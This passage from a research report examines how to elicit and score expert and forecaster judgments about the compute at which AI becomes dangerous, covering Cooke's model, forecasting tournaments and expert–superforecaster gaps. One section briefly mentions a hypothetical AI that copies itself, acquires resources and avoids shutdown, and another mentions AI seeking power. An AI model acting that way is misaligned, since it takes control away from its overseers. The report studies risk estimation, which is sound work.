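For a fairer comparison, they set the weights using 80% of a study's seeds, scored both combinations on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split (45 splits for a study with ten seeds). Performance weights had the higher product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times.

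However, the performance-weighted combination's product was typically 3.36 times that of equal weights on the seeds that had set the weights, but only 1.44 times on held-back seeds. This second ratio varied widely between studies, from 7.5 in one on flight-crew errors to 0.44 in one on surgical procedures, where equal weights did much better. When Cooke and colleagues extended the comparison to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42.

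Most of this advantage comes from narrower distributions. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on held-back seeds was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Colson and Cooke consider a difference of this size small, and in their data performance weights roughly doubled the information score. For many decisions, that gain in information justifies the lower calibration. But a compute limit depends on the low tail, and a distribution that is too narrow there would lead a government to permit more compute than it intended.

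Cooke and colleagues also measured how far the medians were from the truth. The simple average of the experts' medians typically had 1.58 times the error of the performance-weighted combination. They call this a 58% improvement, but it means the error was about 37% smaller. By their measure, averaging the medians with performance weights, without combining whole distributions, improved on the simple average by 43%, and the equally weighted linear pool improved on it by 29%. Replacing the pool's equal weights with performance weights therefore gains only about 22% (1.58 ÷ 1.29). Even this may be an overestimate, because the weights and the errors appear to come from the same seed questions.

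Cooke and colleagues also tested whether good scores reflect skill or luck. If differences between experts were only luck, it shouldn't matter who gave which answer. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times per study, giving every imaginary expert a random colleague's answer to each question. With luck alone, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others, at least within one set of questions. The test also suggests that rejecting luck as the explanation in every panel would be a mistake in about ten of them.

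### Disputes over the evidence

Robert Clemen was the first to question how the model performs on new data. In 2008 he removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights, and tested the combination on the missing seed. According to Colson and Cooke, performance weights outperformed equal weights in only 9 of his 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach in two analyses, finding a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies but not across 40.

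Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Both experts did equally well, so weights based on the likelihood each gave to the results are equal, and the combination gives tails a 50% chance. Removing one tail makes the expert who favours heads look four times as good as the other. The combination then gives tails only a 32% chance and is tested on the missing tail. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse. Over all ten tosses, the combination appears about a hundred times worse than it is.

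This argument is sound, and holding back 20% of the seeds probably introduces a milder form of the same bias, so the 26 wins may slightly understate the advantage. Cooke adds that Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from the published ones, and that he could not identify six of their 28 studies. But the first published version of the code behind Colson and Cooke's own results also contained errors. Colson and Cooke say these were minor and have since been corrected.

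Most of this evidence comes from the model's inventor and his collaborators, as does the account of the critics' work used here. The data are public, so others can check them. Two other critics, Bolger and Rowe, argued in 2015 that only experiments can show whether unequal weights are useful. The 49 studies are applications that clients paid for, and nobody randomly assigned panels to one method or the other.

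Researchers can rarely check estimates of the target itself. Cooke and Goossens describe an exception, a study for a Dutch property investment firm. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts answered 16 seed questions about office rents in large cities and estimated the rents of 15 of the firm's own properties. Performance weighting gave all the weight to one portfolio manager. A year later the rents were known, and over all 31 questions the performance-weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.82, compared with 0.005 for equal weights. The score of 0.82 may overstate its performance, because the calculation treats the 15 targets as additional seeds. On the original seeds, the medians under equal weights were slightly closer to the true values.

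This is encouraging, but the targets were only a year away and closely resembled the seeds.

### Too few questions, too few people

Ten questions provide little evidence for weighting experts. If two more true values had exceeded Anna's upper limit, her counts might have been 1, 3, 3 and 3, and her calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.06. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 in a workshop of a day or more. They show that the chi-squared formula is only a rough approximation with ten questions.

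Hanea and Nane also warn against giving much importance to differences between good scores. In their example, two experts give identical 90% ranges for ten seeds, but one of them gets four medians exactly right. A truth equal to the median counts towards the interval below it, so her counts across the four intervals are 1, 6, 2 and 1. She scores 0.39, while her colleague scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that both are well calibrated. But weights are proportional to these scores, so if the two were equally informative, the expert with four exact medians would get less than half her colleague's weight.

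The seed questions also test the low tail poorly. With ten seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert has a 60% chance that no true value falls below her 5% quantile, so finding none there is weak evidence about her calibration in that tail. The score does not use an expert's 1% quantile.

Removing a single seed question can also change the estimate. In the property study, Cooke and Goossens removed each of the 16 seeds in turn, and for half of them the combined distribution changed about as much as the experts differed from one another.

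Using more experts may make the result less dependent on any one of them. *Cooke's Classical Model* (de Nooy, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, tested the effect of removing each expert in turn from 49 studies. In panels of 21 or more, this hardly changed the calibration score of the performance-weighted combination. Adding seed questions had a less consistent effect. However, few panels are that large, and a combination's estimate of the target can change even if its score stays the same.

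The weight often goes to very few experts. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert received all of it. Hanea and Nane reply that "weight zero does not mean value zero", because the excluded experts still help define the background range and make the panel better able to withstand the loss of a member. Cooke adds that a smaller group has usually already captured what the excluded experts contributed.

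That reply works for the seed questions, where the analyst can check whether dropping an expert makes the combination worse. It is weaker for the target question. If every panel member who gave a low estimate narrowly misses the cut-off, their warning disappears from the result, and the seed scores cannot be used to check whether the remaining experts had taken it into account. An organiser can at least publish the excluded experts' distributions beside the pooled one.

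Picking the best performers doesn't guarantee the best combination either. In the Australian study of aircraft losses, three experts tied for the highest calibration score possible on 13 questions, 0.928, but their combination did worse than each did alone. Sometimes no expert performs well. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, all four experts did so badly that no combination had a calibration score above 0.0001. Hanea and Nane recommend equal weights in such cases, since otherwise the least bad expert may dominate the combination.

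### Ice sheets and a target decades away

The closest precedent for using the classical model to estimate danger-onset compute may be its use on ice sheets. How much ice sheets will add to sea level depends on processes that scientists have never observed at full scale, and governments have to decide how high to build their sea defences long before the answer is known. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues applied the model to this question in a 2019 study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement*. Cooke, a co-author, and his colleagues report that 20 experts answered 16 seed questions, and that agreeing on the best set of questions took longer than writing them.

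The analysts could check the answers to the seed questions, and each expert's score on them determined how much that expert's view of the distant future counted. Cooke and colleagues tested how stable these weights were by recalculating them with every possible set of 13 of the 16 seeds, 560 sets in all. Only eight of the 20 experts received any weight in any set, and for seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1. An expert could therefore go from having no influence to determining the whole estimate, depending on which three questions were left out.

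Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests validate performance weighting as a method but not any particular set of weights. A treaty would depend on the particular set used, because negotiators will receive one estimate from one panel.

Reshuffling the seeds also cannot measure how well performance on them carries over to the target. The weights are justified if people who judge their uncertainty well on today's questions also do so on questions about the distant future. That is plausible for general habits, such as giving ranges wide enough to allow for surprises, but less so for knowledge of the subject. A glaciologist may know precisely how much ice Greenland lost last year and have no special insight into whether part of Antarctica will collapse. Similarly, an engineer may predict the test scores of next year's models well and still be wrong about what it takes to replace a company's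 research staff. The reliability of the weights for AI therefore depends heavily on whether the seeds require similar reasoning to the target.

An earlier ice-sheet study, published in 2013, had ten experts and 11 seeds. Two of the experts received all the weight in the version that Hanea and Nane examined. Removing a third expert, whose weight was zero, lowered the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. Performance weights were clearly better than equal weights on the original seeds, but on held-back seeds their product of calibration and information was only 0.88 times that of equal weights. Colson and Cooke suggest that a result like this could be a reason to use equal weights for that study. Organisers should fix the rule for switching to equal weights, like any pooling rule, before they see the answers.

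## Forecasting tournaments and questions that may never resolve

Cooke's seed questions test experts on facts that somebody already knows or soon will. A forecasting tournament asks people to forecast many future events and rewards those who turn out to be right. This works for elections and oil prices because the results are known by a set date. The training compute at which AI becomes dangerous may never be known, so organisers who want to reward good forecasts of it need something else to score them against.

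### Scoring a forecast

The organisers of a tournament write precise questions, each with a closing date and a rule for how an observed outcome will resolve (settle) it. Participants give probabilities and can change them whenever news arrives. Much of the method comes from tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, funded in the 2010s. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won the first of them. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts on 200 questions. This measure treats forecasts of 51% and 99% alike, so a tournament needs a finer one.

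The usual one is the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her report affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. She therefore gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting what she believes, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. If she believes the probability is 30%, her expected score is 0.21 for reporting 30%, 0.25 for reporting 10% and 0.30 for reporting 0%.

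Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the organisers used the plain distance instead of its square, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting 0%. A panel of experts who all saw a 30% chance of disaster would therefore minimise their expected penalties by reporting 0%.

Prizes can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warns that rewarding the top few forecasters encourages distorted forecasts. Suppose 100 people think an event has a 30% chance, and 99 of them say so. The last person can get a 70% chance of winning outright on that question by saying 0%. The paper's remedies include keeping the winners anonymous and paying a whole group according to its joint score, which also encourages members to share information.

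For a quantity such as compute, an expert gives a whole curve F(x), her probability that the exponent of danger-onset compute is at most x. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to such curves:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here y is the true exponent, and 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each x, the expert's distribution gives a probability that y is at most x, and the integral adds up the Brier scores of these forecasts. Honest reporting minimises each expected Brier score, and therefore the expected total. The total is measured in orders of magnitude, and for an expert who names a single value it equals the distance between that value and y.

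The table shows scores for three experts whose estimates centre on 10^28 FLOP. The first is certain of that value, and the other two give normal distributions for the exponent.

| True value | Certain of 10^28 | Standard deviation of 1 | Standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 0 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 | 2.44 | 1.99 |

The organisers would also have to choose an upper limit for the scale, such as 10^40 FLOP. Otherwise an expert who assigns a 20% chance to no amount of compute being enough would get an infinite score, because 0.04 would be added for every order of magnitude above the true threshold.

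### The design of the XPT

The XPT applied these methods to threats to humanity and added rewards for persuasion. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts reverse the two numbers.

The questions covered AI, biological risks, climate change and nuclear war. A recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, announced three time horizons: less than three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. The short questions were meant to show whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant one. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes, and the next group will resolve in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential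 risk forecasting tournament?*

Participants made forecasts in four stages. They first worked alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth the teams could read another team's reasoning before giving final answers.

For long-range questions, the organisers could not wait for outcomes before paying participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The aim was to reward explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, but on a question about 2100 the organisers could see only whether an explanation changed people's minds, and could not yet check whether the change was in the right direction.

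Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Some participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details. His team had about a dozen members, most of them anonymous. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. A third commenter put the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, so the experts who stayed to argue may not have been typical. A tournament on the compute at which AI becomes dangerous would probably do better with small teams whose members talk to each other.

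### When the outcome affects the scoring

Organisers can give experts a reason to forecast honestly without scoring every forecast. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can check, Lehmann (2024) explains that a proper scoring rule still works if each forecast has only some chance of being scored. For example, organisers could ask experts whether ten studies will replicate and then repeat only one of them.

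The difficulty starts when the chance of scoring depends on the answer. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q. The organisers will score her with probability a if it happens and b if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, her best report is then

p = qa ÷ (qa + (1 − q)b)

This equals q only if a and b are the same. In Lehmann's example, an employee has to estimate the probability that her firm will go bankrupt this quarter, and she gets paid at the end of the quarter. A bankrupt firm won't pay her, so a is zero and her best report is zero, whatever she believes. An expert estimating the probability of a global catastrophe is in the same position.

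A compute limit causes a milder form of this problem. Suppose an expert sees a 50% chance that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would produce a dangerous model. She expects an 80% chance that governments will ban such runs first if they are dangerous, because smaller models will have alarmed them, and a 30% chance if they are not. The organisers cancel the question if there is a ban, so they will score her in 20% of the dangerous cases and 70% of the harmless ones. She can then expect her best score by reporting 22%. If the organisers instead settle the question as "no" whenever no dangerous model appears, she can expect her best score by reporting 10%. Both figures are below the 50% she believes because she expects governments to respond to the danger.

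Without a limit, the outcome may still come too late for negotiators to use. Even if somebody ran the full experiment described in the question about replacing an AI company's research staff, the result would not be available before 2030.

Judges may also disagree about whether a model has replaced the staff. Even if they agree that it has, the question would be hard to score without a figure for the model's training compute. The Manifold market on the first ASL-3 model stalled for lack of such a figure.

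### A run of 10^27 FLOP that falls short

If a company trains a model with 10^27 FLOP in 2027 and the model fails the test, that settles any question about that model. It doesn't show that danger-onset compute is above 10^27 FLOP, because danger-onset compute is the amount that would give a team as skilled as the best an even chance of training a model that passes. If that amount were exactly 10^27 FLOP, half of such attempts would fail.

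How much the failure should change an expert's estimate depends on how likely she thought success was. Suppose she gave a 30% chance that danger-onset compute is at most 10^27 FLOP. If it is, she expects a run of this size to succeed 70% of the time, and if it isn't, 10% of the time. After one failure, her probability becomes

(0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 12.5%

Her probability is now less than half of what it was, but it is still too high for a government that accepts a 10% risk to set its limit at 10^27. A successful run would have raised her probability to only 75%, because the team might have been lucky.

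The calculation assumes that the company tried as hard as the team in the question. A company building a commercial product might skip the years of practice and the months of adding tools. If she thinks such a run would succeed in only 20% of the first set of cases and 2% of the second, the failure lowers her probability from 30% to 26%.

The evidence also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a treaty that still permits 10^27 FLOP in 2029 because a run of that size seemed safe in 2027 would allow runs with nine times the effective compute of the earlier one.

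An analyst who wants to score experts anyway could assume that the failure puts the true value above 10^27 and count only the part of the CRPS below that point. An expert certain of 10^26 would receive a penalty of 1. Experts certain of 10^28 and 10^35 would both receive 0, although their estimates differ by seven orders of magnitude. If larger runs also failed, more of the low estimates would be penalised, but the high ones could be penalised only after a success, and a limit would prevent the larger runs that might succeed. A ranking published in the meantime would favour the least worried experts, whether or not they were right.

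### Predicting the other group

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate with each other, and pay each person more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work carefully and report honestly, her best guess at their median should be her best guess at the truth.

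The forecasters could also all answer zero without doing any work, and each would earn the full prize. In a simple model, Karger and colleagues show that this can't last if everyone knows that at least one participant always works hard, and if everyone believes that careful work leads to the same answer. The second condition is unlikely to hold for danger-onset compute. In the earlier example of two camps, the experts disagree about how the capability arises, and more work might only make each camp more confident.

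Suppose an expert believes the value is 10^26 FLOP and expects the other group's median to be 10^29. If she cares only about the prize, she should report 10^29. If she also cares about stating the truth, her best report is a weighted average of the two exponents. With twice as much weight on the prize as on the truth, that is

(26 + 2 × 29) ÷ 3 = 28

She would report 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times her real estimate, and the organisers would have paid her to weaken her warning.

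The method also discourages people from using knowledge that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will find most of the useful facts. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%. This argument is reasonable for an article published in a little-known language, but no number of outsiders will find an AI company's secret training results. An engineer who knows those results may have the best evidence on the panel but earn more by ignoring it.

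Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten short-term questions about topics such as the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to a Brier-score prize, a reciprocal prize or a prize draw unrelated to accuracy. Errors were scaled so that the prize-draw group's average was zero and lower scores were better. The typical error of people's medians was −0.53 with the Brier prize, −0.52 with the reciprocal prize and −0.34 with the draw. This is good evidence that people try about as hard when predicting skilled forecasters' answers as when predicting events.

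It is weaker evidence for questions that nobody can check. The participants were trying to match a panel of superforecasters, who were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so the two groups were not predicting each other, as Lehmann points out. A comparison using all five quantiles slightly favoured the Brier prize (−0.61 against −0.51), but it was based on the squared distance between each quantile and the truth. A person can score best by giving the same number for all five quantiles, so the comparison cannot show whether either prize produces honest ranges.

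In a second study, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters predicted each other's estimates of American deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies in similar order (a correlation of 0.83). But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 without new policies was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year.

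Forecasters who shared this optimism could still have predicted the other team well. A forecaster who foresaw the true number would have lost money by reporting it. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only 15%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend such measures in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a supplement to scores based on outcomes. But if two groups had read the same reports and made the same mistake about the compute at which AI becomes dangerous, each would score well for matching the other.

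### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed a different solution in 2004. His Bayesian truth serum asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each possible answer. It pays for accurate predictions and adds a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

bonus = ln(actual share giving this answer ÷ predicted share)

Suppose the organisers ask whether AI becomes dangerous below 10^27 FLOP of training compute. All the experts predict that 15% of the panel will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes receive a score of ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15), or 0.69, and those who said no receive ln(0.70 ÷ 0.85), or −0.19.

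The theory relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who believes the answer is yes will expect more colleagues to agree with her than an expert who believes it is no. She should therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate how common her view is, so she expects to score best by answering honestly. Experts with a minority view can score higher under this method than under reciprocal scoring, where they would have to guess the majority's number.

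The original method needs a large panel and a fixed list of answers. The fixed list is a serious problem for a treaty. Asked whether the danger begins below 10^27 FLOP, an expert who sees a 10% chance will answer no, and so will a colleague who sees no chance, so the government won't learn about the 10% it needs to know. The theory also assumes that experts started from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have since seen, which is doubtful for people who have been arguing about AI for years. Experts could also agree in advance on dishonest answers that score at least as well as honest ones.

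In most experiments, researchers tell participants that honest answers will earn the most but don't explain why, so the formula itself isn't tested. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec that Lehmann reviews, people who did not have to donate anything said they would give away 77% of their earnings. People told that honest answers would earn the most said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donations were real. The instruction evidently made people more honest about their own intentions. But experts don't know the danger-onset compute, so their honest answers can still be wrong.

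Panelists can earn a bonus for a shared error. If a popular but mistaken argument leads 90% of the panel to say no when everyone predicted that 80% would, the mistaken majority receives ln(0.90 ÷ 0.80), or 0.12, and the minority that was right receives ln(0.10 ÷ 0.20), or −0.69. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend any of these mechanisms in science, policy or business.

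### Conditional questions

The organisers can also ask about an earlier, observable event. For example, they could ask whether a model that a company trains with at least 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028 will solve a hacking puzzle that took the fastest human team five hours. They cancel the question if nobody trains such a model and otherwise score the forecasts with the Brier score.

This rewards accuracy about the puzzle in the cases where the run takes place. Those cases may not be typical, because companies are more likely to pay for a huge run when smaller ones have gone well. Suppose an expert thinks that current methods are equally likely to be strong or weak:

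| | Chance that a company trains at 10^27 FLOP | Chance that such a model solves the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Methods are strong | 80% | 60% |
| Methods are weak | 20% | 10% |

The methods are strong in four out of five cases where the run happens, so the correct answer to the conditional question is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%. If somebody carried out the run regardless of how promising it looked, the probability would be the average of 60% and 10%, or 35%. A limit is meant to cover anyone who might attempt the run, so negotiators need to know which of the two figures they have.

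Karger and colleagues describe the same problem with mask mandates. Governments are likely to introduce a mandate when many people are dying, so forecasters may correctly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they think masks save lives. The researchers therefore ask forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and that everything else stays the same. But nobody can observe what happens both with and without the mandate under those conditions, so the researchers have to use reciprocal scoring again.

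Even perfect forecasts of whether a model will solve the puzzle don't test whether a model that can solve it is dangerous. If the whole panel wrongly believes that such a model would be harmless, every member can earn an excellent score while underestimating the danger. Conditional questions still seem the most useful of the three substitutes, because real events can correct at least part of the reasoning. The organisers could ask a series of them, with harder tests at larger amounts of compute, and report the step from test results to danger as unscored judgment.

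### Shares of a panel and probabilities

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. To make the question scorable, the institute asked participants what percentage of LEAP panelists would then say each scenario best matched actual progress.

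The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of rapid progress, but a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that these figures were predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning if the forecast is precise.

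Experts with very different beliefs can therefore give the same number. Suppose one expert sees a 25% chance of an AI breakthrough so obvious that 80% of panelists would vote "rapid", and otherwise expects 4% to do so. She should predict a share of 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%, or 23%. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panelists to see it as rapid anyway, would give the same answer.

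A co-author of the report defended the question as a way to reward answers about something hard to measure, and said the institute would add that the scenarios were only the best match. That did not solve the problem of the vote shares, but by early December the institute had corrected the wording in both the report and its announcement. The text now says the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

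A treaty negotiator could make the same mistake with danger-onset compute by reading a predicted vote as a probability of danger. Experts who predict that 10% of a future panel will consider models trained with 10^27 FLOP dangerous may themselves put the risk at 10%, or they may be certain that the models will be harmless and expect a tenth of the panel to disagree. Organisers who need a risk estimate should ask for it directly and ask about the panel's vote separately.

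### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems can now enter tournaments. Most of the strongest are commercial models run inside a program that guides them through searches, calculations and repeated checks. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an Astral Codex Ten essay from mid-2026, reports that humans took the top two places in the latest completed Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, and that an AI from the company Preseen came third. In the next cup's interim results, only two of the ten leading humans had also been in the previous top ten, as had two AI systems, and Preseen's system had fallen to 40th. Because luck affects the rankings so much, the essay calls the contest between the best humans and the best AIs a statistical tie.

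Whether AI systems match superforecasters depends on the questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published in early 2026, notes that the benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters who answered its questions once, in 2024. The AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments. Many of those questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where fast access to data helps. On questions from prediction markets, the superforecasters' error score was 0.40, compared with 0.59 for the best AI. AI systems have improved since then, and Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

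When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect the systems to improve steadily and are preparing a new benchmark. To study questions about cause and effect, they use Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe what happens. Nobody has yet shown how well AI systems forecast events decades away.

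They have a poor record on AI progress, as do the best human forecasters. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters of both kinds gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Observers now list this among a series of forecasts that were too cautious. Some researchers think the misses may be one large mistake that affected many related questions. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from past rates and adjusting slightly works badly for AI.

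Changing the instructions doesn't seem to solve this. According to the institute's researchers, an AI system told to assume fast progress raises all its estimates about AI, without working out what the assumption implies for each question. An organiser could still use AI systems to answer hundreds of intermediate questions cheaply. In one test for the Astral Codex Ten essay, an AI system needed five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Another AI system answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Similar agreement about the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous would be weak evidence of accuracy, because the best humans and the best AI systems have been making the same kind of mistake about AI.

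## How far experts and superforecasters have differed on AI catastrophe

Nobody appears to have asked AI experts and superforecasters about the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous and compared their answers. But both groups have estimated the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. In 2022 the experts' estimates were several times higher than the superforecasters'. By 2026 the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about one smaller kind of harm, but the evidence on the worst outcomes still points to a large gap.

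### The gap in 2022

The XPT had separate questions about catastrophe, defined as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as AI reducing the population to below 5,000. Hadshar reports the medians of about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. The last column shows the experts' median divided by the superforecasters' median.

| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
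|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The groups differed most about near dates and about extinction. The ratios for 2030 deserve little weight, because few people can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-100,000 chance. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". At one point the interview gives 6% and 1% as the two groups' figures for extinction caused by AI, but those are their figures for extinction from any cause.

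The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 (4%) was about twice as likely as one caused by AI. But they thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% versus 0.074%). Although their probabilities differed, the experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share when they had to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity.

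*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions.

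### Eight weeks on a single question

A second project, in April and May 2023, tested that suggestion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. The researchers recruited 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 "concerned" domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy and other people in effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, had recommended the concerned participants. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between these groups doesn't measure the gap between experts and superforecasters in general.

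The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that began by then and kept the population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is much stricter than one that requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Persuasion explained little of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had given AI risk since GPT-4's release.

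The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31 hours, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If no such finding came by 2030, the concerned group would worry less, because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities.

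For the typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Part of the reason is arithmetical. In one of their examples, a concerned participant puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if the event doesn't happen, she will raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two later estimates have to average out to her present one:

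0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

She therefore can't expect the answer to raise or lower her forecast on average. If a sceptic also gives the event a 20% chance, the same is true of him, and neither can expect the gap between their forecasts to shrink as long as she would remain more worried than he is whatever the answer. They can expect it to shrink only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

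The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to involve alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Another of its best cruxes was whether two major powers would declare war by 2030 and fight for at least a year, which could start a race to build more powerful AI. The sceptics' best cruxes involved lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux, so results from ever larger models might do little to reduce the disagreement about catastrophe.

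The groups were much closer on longer-term questions. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that over the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable.

The two groups disagreed about how soon such things might happen. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. The sceptics did not dismiss the risk, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

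### Biological risk and the 2026 survey

Experts and superforecasters came closer to agreement in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk, in which 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities, or about 3% and 14% over ten years. Agreement may be easier here because such an epidemic is far smaller than the catastrophes in the XPT, and specialists can describe step by step how one might start.

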